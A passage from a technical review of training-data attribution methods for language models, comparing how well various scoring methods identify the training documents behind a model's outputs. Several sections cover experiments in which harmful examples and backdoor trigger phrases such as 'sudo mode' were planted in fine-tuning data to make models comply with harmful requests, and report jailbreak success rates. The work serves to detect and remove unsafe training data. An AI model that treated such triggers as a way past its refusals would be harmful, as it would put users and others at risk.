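*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026) repeats the experiment with a retrained control. The team used the same model and corpus and drew 50 facts from the 8,437 that the model had learned in fine-tuning. They kept only facts that the model already answered correctly halfway through training, to exclude late fluctuations. When retrained on the full data with eight new seeds, the model answered 86% of the 50 correctly on average. If reseeding lowered the 2023 models' accuracy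 by a similar 14 points, it would account for all of the BM25 and labelled drops, and about 20 points of the TRAK drop would remain.

The team removed the same number of examples for every method, either 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522, the last being the number of examples that state any of the 50 facts. They went through the facts in turn, removing the next-ranked example for each, until they reached that number. For each removal set they trained eight models and compared them with control models that had the same seeds.

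They tested each method as published and with the corrections from the fact-tracing experiments. The main correction replaces the cross-entropy gradient with the log-odds gradient or, for TRAK, drops the factor $1-p$. "Top ten" means only a document's ten highest-scoring token positions count. The table shows the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points. The last two columns are for the largest budget.

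| Removed by | 2,000 | 5,000 | 11,522 | Share of labelled examples removed | Drop on related facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK, published | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, published | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Gradient dot product, published | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
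| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 8 | 22 | 22 | 17% | 8.4 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds, top ten | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Labelled examples | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

The log-odds gradient helped all three methods at every budget. At the largest budget, it added 32 points to TRAK, 15 to EK-FAC and 16 to the dot product, with standard errors of three points or less. Restricting the score to the top tokens made little difference. These retraining results provide causal evidence for the log-odds correction, which fact tracing could not.

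At the largest budget, BM25 produced a drop of 15 points. This was larger than the drops for published TRAK and the published dot product, half the drop for published EK-FAC, and smaller than the drops for all the corrected methods. The comparison with the corrected dot product is uncertain, because the BM25 figure comes from three seeds and has a standard error of five points. The labelled removals also used one to three seeds. The standard errors cover variation between seeds but not the choice of 50 facts, which could change all the drops by several points.

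Accounting for curvature, as EK-FAC does, made a difference here. With log-odds gradients, removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest harmed the retrained model twice as much as removing those the plain dot product ranked highest. The two methods had tied on the benchmark's simplest invented facts.

The published version of TRAK produced a drop of 8 points in the newer experiment, much smaller than the 34 points in 2023, even after allowing for the baseline. The newer experiment computed scores from one model, while Park and colleagues combined ten models trained on random subsets. It also removed fewer examples and scored only the answer tokens. Any of these differences could have weakened TRAK, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The drop didn't grow between 2,000 and 11,522 deletions, so removing the extra 9,500 examples seems to have had no further effect on these facts.

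Removing every labelled example had surprisingly little effect in both experiments. The model still answered 88% of the facts correctly in the 2023 experiment and about three quarters in the repetition. Removing EK-FAC's best set of documents did five times as much damage, even though it left most of the labelled examples in place.

Some of that damage was not specific to the 50 facts. The last column gives the drop on 5,797 other facts that share a relation with one of them, such as other people's places of birth. Removing the documents ranked highest by the corrected methods lowered accuracy on these facts by 8 to 15 points, a third of the drop on the target facts, while accuracy on facts in other relations changed by at most 4 points. The team's explanation is that the model learns from some top-ranked documents what kind of answer a relation takes. Such a document is a real cause of the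 model's answer, but someone looking for the source of one fact would probably not want it at the top of the list. Neither FTRACE-TREX experiment removed random documents for comparison. The stable accuracy on unrelated facts partly makes up for this, since it shows that losing under 1% of the corpus did little general harm.

### DATE-LM's false facts and unsafe examples

Jiao and colleagues ran a removal test on DATE-LM, where half the training examples for each of 20 entities contain a consistent substitution. For example, a model trained on texts that replace Italy with Canada may complete "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The team kept only the questions that the model answered with the substitution in all five attempts. They then deleted the ten training examples each method ranked highest for each entity, and retrained. The table shows the share of false answers that remained,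 so lower is better. LESS is a cosine-based gradient method designed to choose fine-tuning data.

| Removed by | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.273 |
| RepSim | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.202 |
| EK-FAC | 0.155 | 0.148 | |
| DataInf | 0.155 | 0.194 | |
| LESS | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.230 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.325 |

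The paper concludes that attribution beats the baselines, but only the gradient cosine beats both BM25 and RepSim on all three models. The dot product is worse than BM25 on both Llama models, and RepSim does better than EK-FAC on Pythia.

The differences between methods on Pythia are too small to interpret. The validation set had about 275 questions, and Pythia gave the false answer to 9% of them, which leaves at most 25 questions for the test. With so few questions, the sampling error on a rate near 0.15 is about 0.07, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods. The team averages five runs, but these are repeated answers from the same retrained model, so averaging them doesn't reduce the noise from the training seed.

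The table also has no row for random removal or for retraining on the full data. The original model's rate was 1 because of how the test cases were selected, so some of the fall in every row may come from reseeding. This matters most for the gradient cosine's 0.010. About 1,240 training examples contained a false fact, and the test deleted at most 200 examples, so it removed at most about a sixth of the false ones. It would be surprising if that eliminated nearly all the false answers, and the test is worth repeating with more seeds.

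Still, fact tracing and removal can give very different results. On the largest model, RepSim and the gradient cosine had almost the same recall, but the false-answer rates after removal were 0.202 and 0.010, respectively. Jiao and colleagues saw a similar difference on a version of FTRACE with 285 facts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 found 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50 and LESS found 4%. Yet the model answered fewer questions correctly after LESS's top ten examples were removed (29%) than after BM25's were (39%).

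They also tested removal on unsafe behaviour by mixing fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, deleting the 30 items that each method ranked as most unsafe, and retraining. Attacks succeeded least often after LESS's deletions in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter model on jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 55% after LESS, 59% after Wildguard (a classifier trained to recognise harmful text) and 74% after RepSim. Wildguard had been better than LESS at detecting the unsafe examples on average. However, several of the nine gaps were only a point or two, and these results also average over repeated answers instead of repeated trainings.

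### Tests with separate removals for each query

To test SOURCE by targeted removal, Bae and colleagues removed a separate set of training examples for each of the 100 test items in a task. They chose items that models from all five seeds had classified correctly, which avoids most of the selection problem. They then retrained with three seeds per removal set to see which items the models misclassified.

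Only one of the four tasks, RTE, involves language. In it, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the examples SOURCE chose flipped more RTE predictions than deleting those chosen by RepSim, TracIn, TRAK or influence functions. This language result covers only a text classifier, because the team tested GPT-2 with the LDS but not with targeted removal. On the CIFAR-10 image task, another method had a higher LDS than SOURCE, but SOURCE was better at finding examples whose removal caused an error.

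Park and colleagues ran a related experiment on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, they deleted 400 training pairs, retrained the model ten times and averaged the results. Deleting TRAK's top 400 lowered the similarity between the model's representations of the image and its caption by 0.36, while deleting the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own representation space lowered it by 0.11. Deleting TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect.

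Few teams have retrained a generative language model from scratch to test data attribution. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* to check their method, DABGO. It reverses the usual calculation by updating the model on a generated text and measuring the effect on training passages. Starting from the trained model, DABGO takes ten steps that make the text more probable and, separately, ten that make it less probable. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two resulting models. The method assumes that if learning the output changes the model's loss on a passage, then learning the passage would have changed the output too.

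The attribution method DABGO was tested on a small GPT-2-style model trained on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For each of four generated texts, the top 20, 50 or 100 passages (0.1% to 0.6% of the training set) were deleted, and a new model was trained each time. Removing DABGO's passages consistently led to a higher loss on the generated text than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko, a text-embedding model.

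Four texts is a very small sample, and Berdoz and colleagues describe only one new model per removal set, with no random-removal control. Their version of TrackStar also omits the part of its curvature correction that depends on the queries. They cut the books into 256-token passages starting every 128 tokens, so almost every sentence appears in two passages and stays in the training data if a method removes only one of them.

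### When either of two documents is enough

Overlapping passages are a simple case of redundancy. Suppose documents A and B state the same fact, and the measured output is 1 (a correct answer to a question) if the model trained on either document and 0 if it trained on neither. Removing only A or only B leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out effects are 0, but removing both documents lowers the output from 1 to 0.

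Suppose we fit a linear datamodel to random subsets in which each document has an independent chance of one half of being included. The coefficient of A is the average output with A minus the average output without it. The output is always 1 with A, but without A it is 1 only when B is present, which is half the time. So A gets a coefficient of 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, and by symmetry so does B.

If $n$ documents state the fact and each subset includes a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus, the same reasoning gives each document a coefficient of

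$$1 - \big(1 - (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big) = (1-\alpha)^{n-1}.$$

With two copies, the coefficients happen to add up to the true joint effect at $\alpha = 1/2$. With ten copies, each coefficient is 1/512, so they sum to about 0.02, although removing all ten would still lower the output by 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, each subset includes nearly every document, and the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out effect of 0.

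When documents are redundant, which method scores better can depend on the test. Suppose we add a document C that raises the output by 0.1 whatever else is present. One method scores A, B and C by their exact leave-one-out effects, and a second scores them by their datamodel coefficients.

| Test | Scores 0, 0, 0.1 | Scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with leave-one-out effects | 1 | −1 |
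| LDS over all eight subsets | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Drop after removing the top document | 0.1 | 0 |
| Drop after removing the top two | 0.1 | 1 |

The first method predicts single removals perfectly but is poor at finding the group of documents that matters. The second has the higher LDS, but does worse on the removal test at $k = 1$ and better at $k = 2$. Both sets of scores are valid because they measure the effects of different interventions. A report of a removal result should therefore state $k$, and a curve over several values of $k$ is more informative than a single point.

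Top-$k$ removal uses only the order of the scores. A method could give each of ten redundant documents a score of 0.002 and still pass if every other document scored lower. This may be part of why the log-odds gradient did so well on FTRACE-TREX. The cross-entropy gradient of a well-learned fact is tiny, which roughly matches the effect of removing one of many copies, but it ranks the copies below unrelated documents.

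Redundancy could also explain the results of removing the labelled documents. Unlabelled documents that imply the fact, or teach a pattern that leads to it, could be enough for the model to learn it. mT5's pretraining data also included Wikipedia, so the model may have partly learned the answers before fine-tuning, and deleting fine-tuning data cannot undo that.

### Choosing the most influential group

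The top $k$ documents only approximate the set of $k$ documents whose removal would do the most damage. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten documents from a thousand, so an evaluator can't try them all. The ten documents with the largest true individual effects form the most damaging group if effects add up. Otherwise, an evaluator who knows every individual effect exactly may still not be able to identify that group, as the first method's scores for A, B and C show.

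One improvement is to delete the top document, recompute the scores without it, and repeat. If a method deletes A first, B's leave-one-out effect rises from 0 to 1, and B is deleted next. But if the scores are exact leave-one-out effects, the procedure deletes C first, and A and B both still score 0. If the corpus has a thousand other documents with small effects, the procedure might delete all of them before A or B. Reliably finding A and B requires testing pairs, and a corpus of a million documents has about 500 billion pairs. Berdoz and colleagues call attribution to groups an open problem, because documents can reinforce or oppose one another in ways that individual scores do not capture.

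Approximate scores can still find influential groups of training examples. Park and colleagues looked for small sets of training images whose removal would make an image classifier misclassify a given test image. TRAK scores computed from 100 models worked about as well as datamodel scores computed from 50,000 models.

If removing a set of documents removes the behaviour, the size of that set is an upper limit on how many documents the behaviour depends on, since a smaller set might work too. Similarly, removing the 11,522 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest caused a 46-point drop, so the most damaging set of that size would cause a drop at least as large. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the method may have ranked the wrong documents, or the corpus may support the fact so heavily that the model would have learned it whichever set of that size was removed.

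## When similarity scores match or beat influence functions

In the removal tests, removing the examples chosen by the best gradient methods did more damage than removing those chosen by BM25 or RepSim. On other tests, comparing hidden states, as RepSim does, works better than influence functions that take far more computation. Whether this counts against influence functions depends on what those other tests measure.

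In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared embedding similarity with four gradient-based methods on BERT text models. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports that, in this study, some plain gradient methods ranked training examples much as Hessian-based methods did, though the latter need more computation. Similarity rankings and gradient rankings correlated only modestly. Methods can evidently disagree about most of the training set and still be about equally useful, since the 2021 study and later work found that similarity scores could replace gradient methods on practical tasks, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset.

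### Harmful examples, classes and triggers

Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind LoRIF) made the strongest case against influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluding that they mostly do not. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on small datasets containing distinct groups of examples. For each query, they treated one group as the true sources and checked whether a method ranked that group's examples first. They compared RepSim, which used the final layer's hidden state at the last token, with the plain gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf.

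In one task, they mixed 20 harmful requests and their compliant answers with 20, 60 or 230 benign examples. The queries were harmful, and the 20 harmful examples counted as the sources. (The paper's text gives different benign counts, but the percentages in its results fit these.) A second task used three datasets of 1,000 examples each, whose classes were five emotions, ten sentence transformations and ten templates for arithmetic problems, respectively. The sources were the training examples in the query's class. In a third task, phrases such as "sudo mode" at the end of a harmful request triggered compliance, and the sources were the examples with the same trigger.

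Accuracy is the share of queries whose top-ranked training example belongs to the right group. Coverage is the share of a group of $c$ examples that appears in the top $c$. A random ranking would score the group's share of the training set on both measures, which is 8% for 20 harmful examples among 250. The table gives accuracy followed by coverage, in percent.

| Task | Random | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
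| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2, 20 harmful of 40 | 50 | 95.0 / 65.4 | 95.0 / 65.5 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 97.5 / 97.9 |
| Llama2, 20 harmful of 250 | 8 | 0.1 / 13.4 | 0.3 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 13.6 | 97.7 / 51.3 |
| Mistral, 20 harmful of 250 | 8 | 21.2 / 10.7 | 21.2 / 10.8 | 10.0 / 10.1 | 96.0 / 16.1 |
| Llama2, emotions | 20 | 26.7 / 23.3 | 27.2 / 23.4 | 33.2 / 27.5 | 88.5 / 48.0 |
| Llama2, sentence transformations | 10 | 14.0 / 12.6 | 15.0 / 12.9 | 39.0 / 24.4 | 100 / 98.3 |
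| Llama2, arithmetic | 10 | 98.0 / 85.1 | 98.0 / 85.1 | 99.0 / 85.2 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama2, five triggers | 17 | 42.6 / 24.8 | 42.6 / 24.9 | 26.0 / 26.9 | 100 / 91.3 |

(The 17% assumes that requests without a trigger form a sixth group of equal size.)

RepSim scores highest in every row, usually by a wide margin, but its coverage is weaker than its accuracy. When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, its top 20 included about ten of them on Llama2 and only three on Mistral. Deleting its top 20 from the Mistral data would leave about 17 harmful examples, compared with about 18 for the gradient methods.

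The dot product's accuracy of 0.1% is also odd, because random guessing would get 8%. A benign example with an unusually large gradient may top nearly every ranking. In the paper's illustration, the dot product and LiSSA both trace instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. Cosine similarity would remove the advantage of a large gradient, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

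### Is the damped inverse Hessian close to the identity?

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure of influence functions, and the most technical concerns the Hessian. They argue that a model fine-tuned with LoRA has a Hessian of low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. They claim that the damped inverse is then nearly a multiple of the identity matrix,

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I,$$

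with an error of about $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda^2$. Multiplying by $I/\lambda$ rescales every score equally, so an influence function would produce the same ranking as the dot product.

Their proof expands the inverse as $\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(I - \frac{H}{\lambda} + \frac{H^2}{\lambda^2} - \dots\big)$. This series converges only if every curvature is smaller than $\lambda$, whatever the rank. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the inverse changes from $1/\lambda$ to $1/(h+\lambda)$, a reduction by the fraction

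$$\frac{h}{h+\lambda}.$$

If $h$ is 1% of $\lambda$, the reduction is 1% and the approximation is good. The reduction is 50% if $h$ equals $\lambda$, and 99% if $h$ is 99 times $\lambda$. So the claim fails along any direction where $h$ exceeds $\lambda$.

A low-rank Hessian guarantees only that most directions are flat, and those directions may not affect the attribution scores. Many attribution methods approximate the Hessian by $G^\top G$, where each row of $G$ is one example's gradient. If a direction $u$ has zero curvature under this approximation, then $u^\top G^\top G u = \lVert Gu \rVert^2 = 0$, so every training gradient is orthogonal to $u$. The training gradients therefore lie entirely in the curved directions, the only ones where the inverse of the damped Hessian can differ from $I/\lambda$.

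Suppose a model has a thousand parameters, the curvature is 99 along the first and nearly zero along the others, and $\lambda = 1$. The first diagonal entry of the damped inverse is 0.01 and the other 999 are about 1, so the matrix would look like the identity when plotted. Let the query's gradient be 1 along each of the first two parameters and zero elsewhere. Document A has a gradient of 10 along the first parameter only, and document B has a gradient of 1 along the second only. The dot product gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. With the damped inverse, A scores 0.1 and B still scores about 1, which reverses the ranking.

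The usual choice of damping makes the claim harder to defend. Li and colleagues used the damping $\lambda$ of Grosse and colleagues, which is a tenth of the average curvature according to the *LoRIF* paper by Li and colleagues. The largest curvature is at least the average, or $10\lambda$, so the inverse shrinks that direction by a factor of at least 11. Low rank makes the departure from the identity larger. If only 1% of directions have any curvature and no curvature is negative, as with $G^\top G$, the average curvature in those directions is 100 times the overall average, or $1{,}000\lambda$. The simulation supporting the claim used randomly generated matrices and a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1, so it didn't test the Hessian of a language model.

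LiSSA and the dot product did give nearly identical results in most of the experiments, but there is a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues ran LiSSA for only ten updates. Along a direction with damped curvature $\mu$, ten updates starting from the gradient itself multiply it by

$$\alpha \sum_{j=0}^{10} (1 - \alpha\mu)^j.$$

This factor is $\alpha$ when $\alpha\mu = 1$ and approaches $11\alpha$ as $\alpha\mu$ approaches zero. So if $\alpha\mu$ is at most 1 in every direction, ten updates can stretch the flattest direction at most 11 times as much as the steepest, while the exact inverse might require a ratio of thousands.

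DataInf has a different problem, because it replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. If two examples contribute curvatures of 0 and 18 along some direction and $\lambda = 1$, the exact factor is $1/10$, while DataInf uses the average of 1 and $1/19$, which is 0.53. DataInf also reached 39.0% accuracy on sentence transformations, against 14.0% for the dot product, which is hard to explain if the Hessian term has no effect. These experiments therefore show that two approximations are weak on small LoRA datasets. They didn't include EK-FAC, and in the GPT-2 experiments a curvature term raised the LDS about fivefold over the dot product.

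### Convergence and parameter change

A second explanation is that fine-tuned models have not settled at a minimum. When Li and colleagues measured accuracy at successive checkpoints, RepSim stayed accurate while DataInf and the dot product fluctuated. They suggest that gradients stop pointing consistently towards a minimum as training converges. Memorisation could cause the same pattern, because the gradient of a well-learned token is nearly zero and training on the mixed datasets could last for 50 epochs. Either way, the fluctuation is a weakness of scores that use only the final checkpoint. RepSim's steadiness is weaker evidence in its favour, because a steady score can still fail to predict the effect of removing training data.

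Their third explanation is the one they call most fundamental. Influence functions start from a change in the parameters, and Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't track a change in behaviour. They compared Llama2 before fine-tuning with three fine-tuned versions:

| Models compared | Difference in attack success (points) | Distance between parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original and benign | 0.24 | 0.13 |
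| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Benign and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Benign and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests, so distance alone is a poor guide to behaviour. Influence functions, however, depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its length, because they multiply the change by the gradient of the measured output, $\nabla f$. If $\nabla f = (1, 0)$, a move of $(0.13, 0)$ changes the output by 0.13 and a move of $(0, 0.13)$ doesn't change it at all.

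The distances in the table fit this account. If two moves of length 0.13 end 0.18 apart, the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{0.13^2 + 0.13^2 - 0.18^2}{2 \times 0.13^2} = 0.04,$$

so the benign and harmful moves were almost perpendicular. But the overall direction doesn't separate safe from unsafe models either, because the mixed model is equally far from the benign and the harmful one. What matters to the formula is the part of each move that lies along $\nabla f$. Li and colleagues could have tested their explanation by computing $\nabla f^\top \Delta\theta$ for each model and comparing it with the measured change. The linear estimate might well have failed, since going from almost no compliance to 90% is a large change, but the distances alone can't settle the matter.

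### Sharing a category with the query

A more basic objection is that Li and colleagues treated the training examples in the query's category as the correct answers. They assumed these examples were the influential ones and didn't check by removing individual examples and retraining.

The assumption has the most support in the harmful-data task. Llama2 complied with 0.24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 0.48% after training on benign data alone and 90.48% after training on a mixture of benign and harmful data. The harmful examples as a group clearly caused the compliance. But these rates don't show which of the 20 harmful examples mattered, and perhaps any five would have been enough. Nor do they show which examples made a particular harmful response more probable. Such a response is often a numbered list of steps, a format that benign examples can also teach if they contain numbered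 lists.

The assumption holds less well for triggers. An example with the trigger "do anything now" may teach the model to comply whenever an odd phrase follows the request, in which case it also helps explain the response to "sudo mode". The evaluation would still count that example as a wrong answer. For emotions, an example from another class can affect the model's output because it teaches the model the boundary between classes.

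RepSim has an advantage on these tasks whether or not its top documents caused the model's output. A model that has learned to tell ten sentence transformations apart will probably have hidden states that cluster by transformation, so a query's nearest neighbour will usually share its class. In the trigger data, examples with the same trigger also share wording in their answers. In the paper's samples, the answers after one trigger open with "Sure daddy!" and those after another with "Good!". BM25 might have done well here too, but the experiment didn't include it.

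Li and colleagues did retrain in one experiment. For each method, they pooled the examples it ranked highest for the test queries, fine-tuned a new model on only those examples, and measured its accuracy. RepSim's selections produced more accurate models on emotions and sentence transformations. On arithmetic, models trained on any method's selection were about as accurate as one trained on the full dataset.

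This tests whether the selected examples are enough to teach the task, not whether the method predicts the effect of removing them. A selection that covers every class will do well, and a method that returns the same few outliers for every query will do badly. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the pooled selections, so some may have contained fewer distinct examples than others. The experiment shows that RepSim chose more useful data for these tasks, but not whether its scores predict the effect of any one example.

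### RepSim on tests that change the model

The LDS does test predictions about retrained models, and RepSim performs very poorly on it. In *LoRIF*, by Li and colleagues, RepSim scores 0.010 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.058 for the gradient dot product and 0.394 for EK-FAC. RepSim's score has a margin of error of 0.009 from the choice of queries alone, and using only 100 subsets adds more uncertainty, so the score is indistinguishable from zero.

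The set-up was unfavourable to RepSim, though. RepSim compared the hidden states at the last token, which partly reflect the model's prediction of the next word, and the 512-token training sequences could end mid-sentence. In the classification and trigger tasks, by contrast, the last token comes at the natural end of a text. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens might have raised the LDS, but the experiment used only the last token.

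The same paper makes a second comparison on OLMo-3-7B, which its developers had fine-tuned on 2.2 million examples. The researchers generated answers to 1,000 questions and, for each answer, ran the tail-patch test on the top eight training examples as a single batch.

| Method | Rise in the answer's probability (%) | Stored data (GiB) | Seconds for 1,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RepSim | 0.144 | 17 | 7 |
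| Gradient dot product | 0.411 | 1,639 | 781 |
| LoGra | 0.546 | 1,639 | 782 |
| LoRIF, larger setting | 0.986 | 647 | 470 |

RepSim's examples helped least in the tail-patch test, although that test favours gradient methods. But RepSim used about a hundredth of the storage and time that the dot product did, which may be a good tradeoff for someone who only needs a first list of documents to read.

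These results are compatible with the category tests because a hidden state can identify other texts of the same kind without containing much information about how training on those texts changed the model.

### Finding unsafe examples in ordinary conversations

DATE-LM, the benchmark from Jiao and colleagues, includes a harder version of the harmful-data task. It uses the data from their removal test on unsafe behaviour, in which 66 to 97 unsafe examples make up less than 1% of the training set. The unsafe examples come from the ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench datasets. An evaluator scores every training example against 10 to 30 held-out unsafe examples and averages the scores.

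A second version adds 66 to 121 "safety-aligned" examples, in which the response refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour, so deleting them by mistake could make the model less safe.

The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision as recall of the unsafe examples rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores less than 0.01. Each cell gives the result without refusals, then with them.

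| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RepSim | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.563 / 0.328 | 0.552 / 0.304 | |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | |

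RepSim is best on both Llama models and second to LESS on Pythia. The gradient cosine beats the dot product in every cell, which supports the suspicion that the comparison on Llama2 and Mistral put gradient methods at a disadvantage by leaving out the cosine. The curvature-based methods, DataInf and EK-FAC, improve little on the dot product here.

Every method gets much worse when the training data include refusals. On JailbreakBench with the two 1B models, all the gradient methods scored at least 0.999 without refusals in the data, but between 0.37 and 0.60 with refusals included. RepSim's score with the 8B model also dropped, from 0.980 to 0.514. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are highly sensitive to style even when the intent differs.

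The score of the classifier Wildguard barely changed, going from 0.827 to 0.817. Wildguard can be run without the fine-tuned model or any sample of that model's bad behaviour, which makes it the better choice for filtering a dataset in most of these settings, although RepSim beat it on the 8B model without refusals. Some other classifiers did much worse, with OpenAI's moderation service scoring 0.269 and 0.253.

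Detecting unsafe examples still isn't evidence of their influence, and the benchmark's retraining results provide little evidence of it either. On JailbreakBench with the 8B model, attacks succeeded 60% of the time after training on all the data and 56% after training on the benign data alone, so the unsafe examples accounted for about four points. Yet in the removal test, the rate for RepSim was 74%, even though RepSim had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly. A difference of that size probably comes from retraining noise and a small set of test prompts, so it is weak evidence of whether RepSim or LESS found the more harmful examples.

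### What the loss on a response measures

The AUPRC figures come from a favourable choice of query. Jiao and colleagues used held-out prompts paired with the unsafe responses in the datasets, but an engineer investigating an alarming answer would start from what the model itself wrote. When the team used Pythia-1B's own responses, attribution nearly stopped working. LESS fell from 0.388 to 0.097 on ToxicChat, from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench, and the last two scores are no better than random. The team blamed noisy gradients from the model's responses and therefore used the datasets' responses in the main comparison.

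Part of the difficulty may be that the measured output is the loss on the whole response. That loss depends on every token, and so on topic, vocabulary and layout, while the trait of interest may depend on only a few tokens. Suppose an unsafe response has 100 tokens and the first determines whether the model complies or refuses. One training example lowers the loss on that token by 2 and doesn't affect the others, so the average loss falls by 0.02. Another example, which teaches numbered lists, lowers the loss on each of the other 99 tokens by 0.05, so the average falls by about 0.05. An accurate influence function would rank the list example higher, even though only the first example made the model more likely to comply.

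For questions about a trait, a better output to measure might be the difference between the log-probabilities of complying and refusing. The influence formula stays the same, because $f$ can be any differentiable function of the parameters. Measuring this difference might also separate unsafe examples from refusals, because they push it in opposite directions. The DATE-LM experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't report RepSim's score with the model's own responses, so we can't tell whether that score would have fallen less than the score for influence functions.

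The same point limits the criticism of influence functions in the harmful-data task. If a benign example with a numbered list really did lower the loss on the harmful response, ranking it first was correct for the measured output, even though it didn't help someone looking for harmful training data.

### Choosing data to train on

Jiao and colleagues also tested whether attribution can pick good training data. In the pretraining version, they chose 100,000 of a million web documents, continued training a 1B model on them, and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. When training continued from the 30,000-step checkpoint, the average was 49.83% with random selection, 50.23% with RepSim, and 50.26% with both BM25 and the gradient cosine. A classifier that rates a document's educational value did best, at 50.63%. Rerunning a method with a new seed changed the average by about 0.1 points,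 so BM25, RepSim and the gradient cosine effectively tied. But selecting and training with the gradient cosine took an estimated 11 times as much computation as random selection, while BM25 added almost none.

Gradient methods did worse in the fine-tuning version, where the team chose 10,000 of 200,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B. RDS+ is a variant of RepSim that averages the hidden states over all tokens, giving later tokens more weight.

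| Selected by | General knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Neither gradient method beat the random average on any benchmark. The three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU, so most of the gaps are small. However, RDS+ beat all three random selections on MMLU and BBH.

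Unlike the detection tasks, this test trains new models, but it measures whether the selected examples make a useful training set together, which is different from attribution. A useful training set needs variety, and the examples with the highest individual scores may be redundant. The pretraining experiment gives some evidence of this, because changing how random the selection was could move a method from better than random selection to worse.

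### How far the methods agree

If RepSim succeeded because it approximated influence functions, the two would rank documents similarly. Schoenegger and Roth tested this kind of agreement. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and DATE-LM's altered facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared 12 attribution methods on 1,000 random documents.

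Four of the methods use gradients, including one that uses DataInf's approximation of the inverse Hessian. Three use the model's internal states, two use separate text-embedding models, and the other three use word overlap.

They measured agreement in three ways. Representational alignment measures whether two methods' vectors put the same documents close together. Functional alignment is the rank correlation between the scores that two methods give to the documents for one query. Cross-method predictability is how often the difference between one method's scores for two documents correctly predicts which of them another method ranks higher. They tested this on 2,000 random pairs of documents per query, where guessing would be right half the time.

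Agreement was generally high within families and low across them. Within families, representational alignment was strong, but functional alignment was only moderate. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only within families, and the only cross-family pairings above 0.65 were between word overlap and text embeddings. Gradient methods and RepSim therefore agreed on fewer than two thirds of pairs. The pattern was stable across models, though the dataset had a somewhat larger effect on most measures.

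Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings correlate poorly. They suggest this might explain why different families of methods do similarly well in practice. Their main example is the inverse-Hessian method, which was highly predictable from the plain gradient methods but had negligible functional alignment with them.

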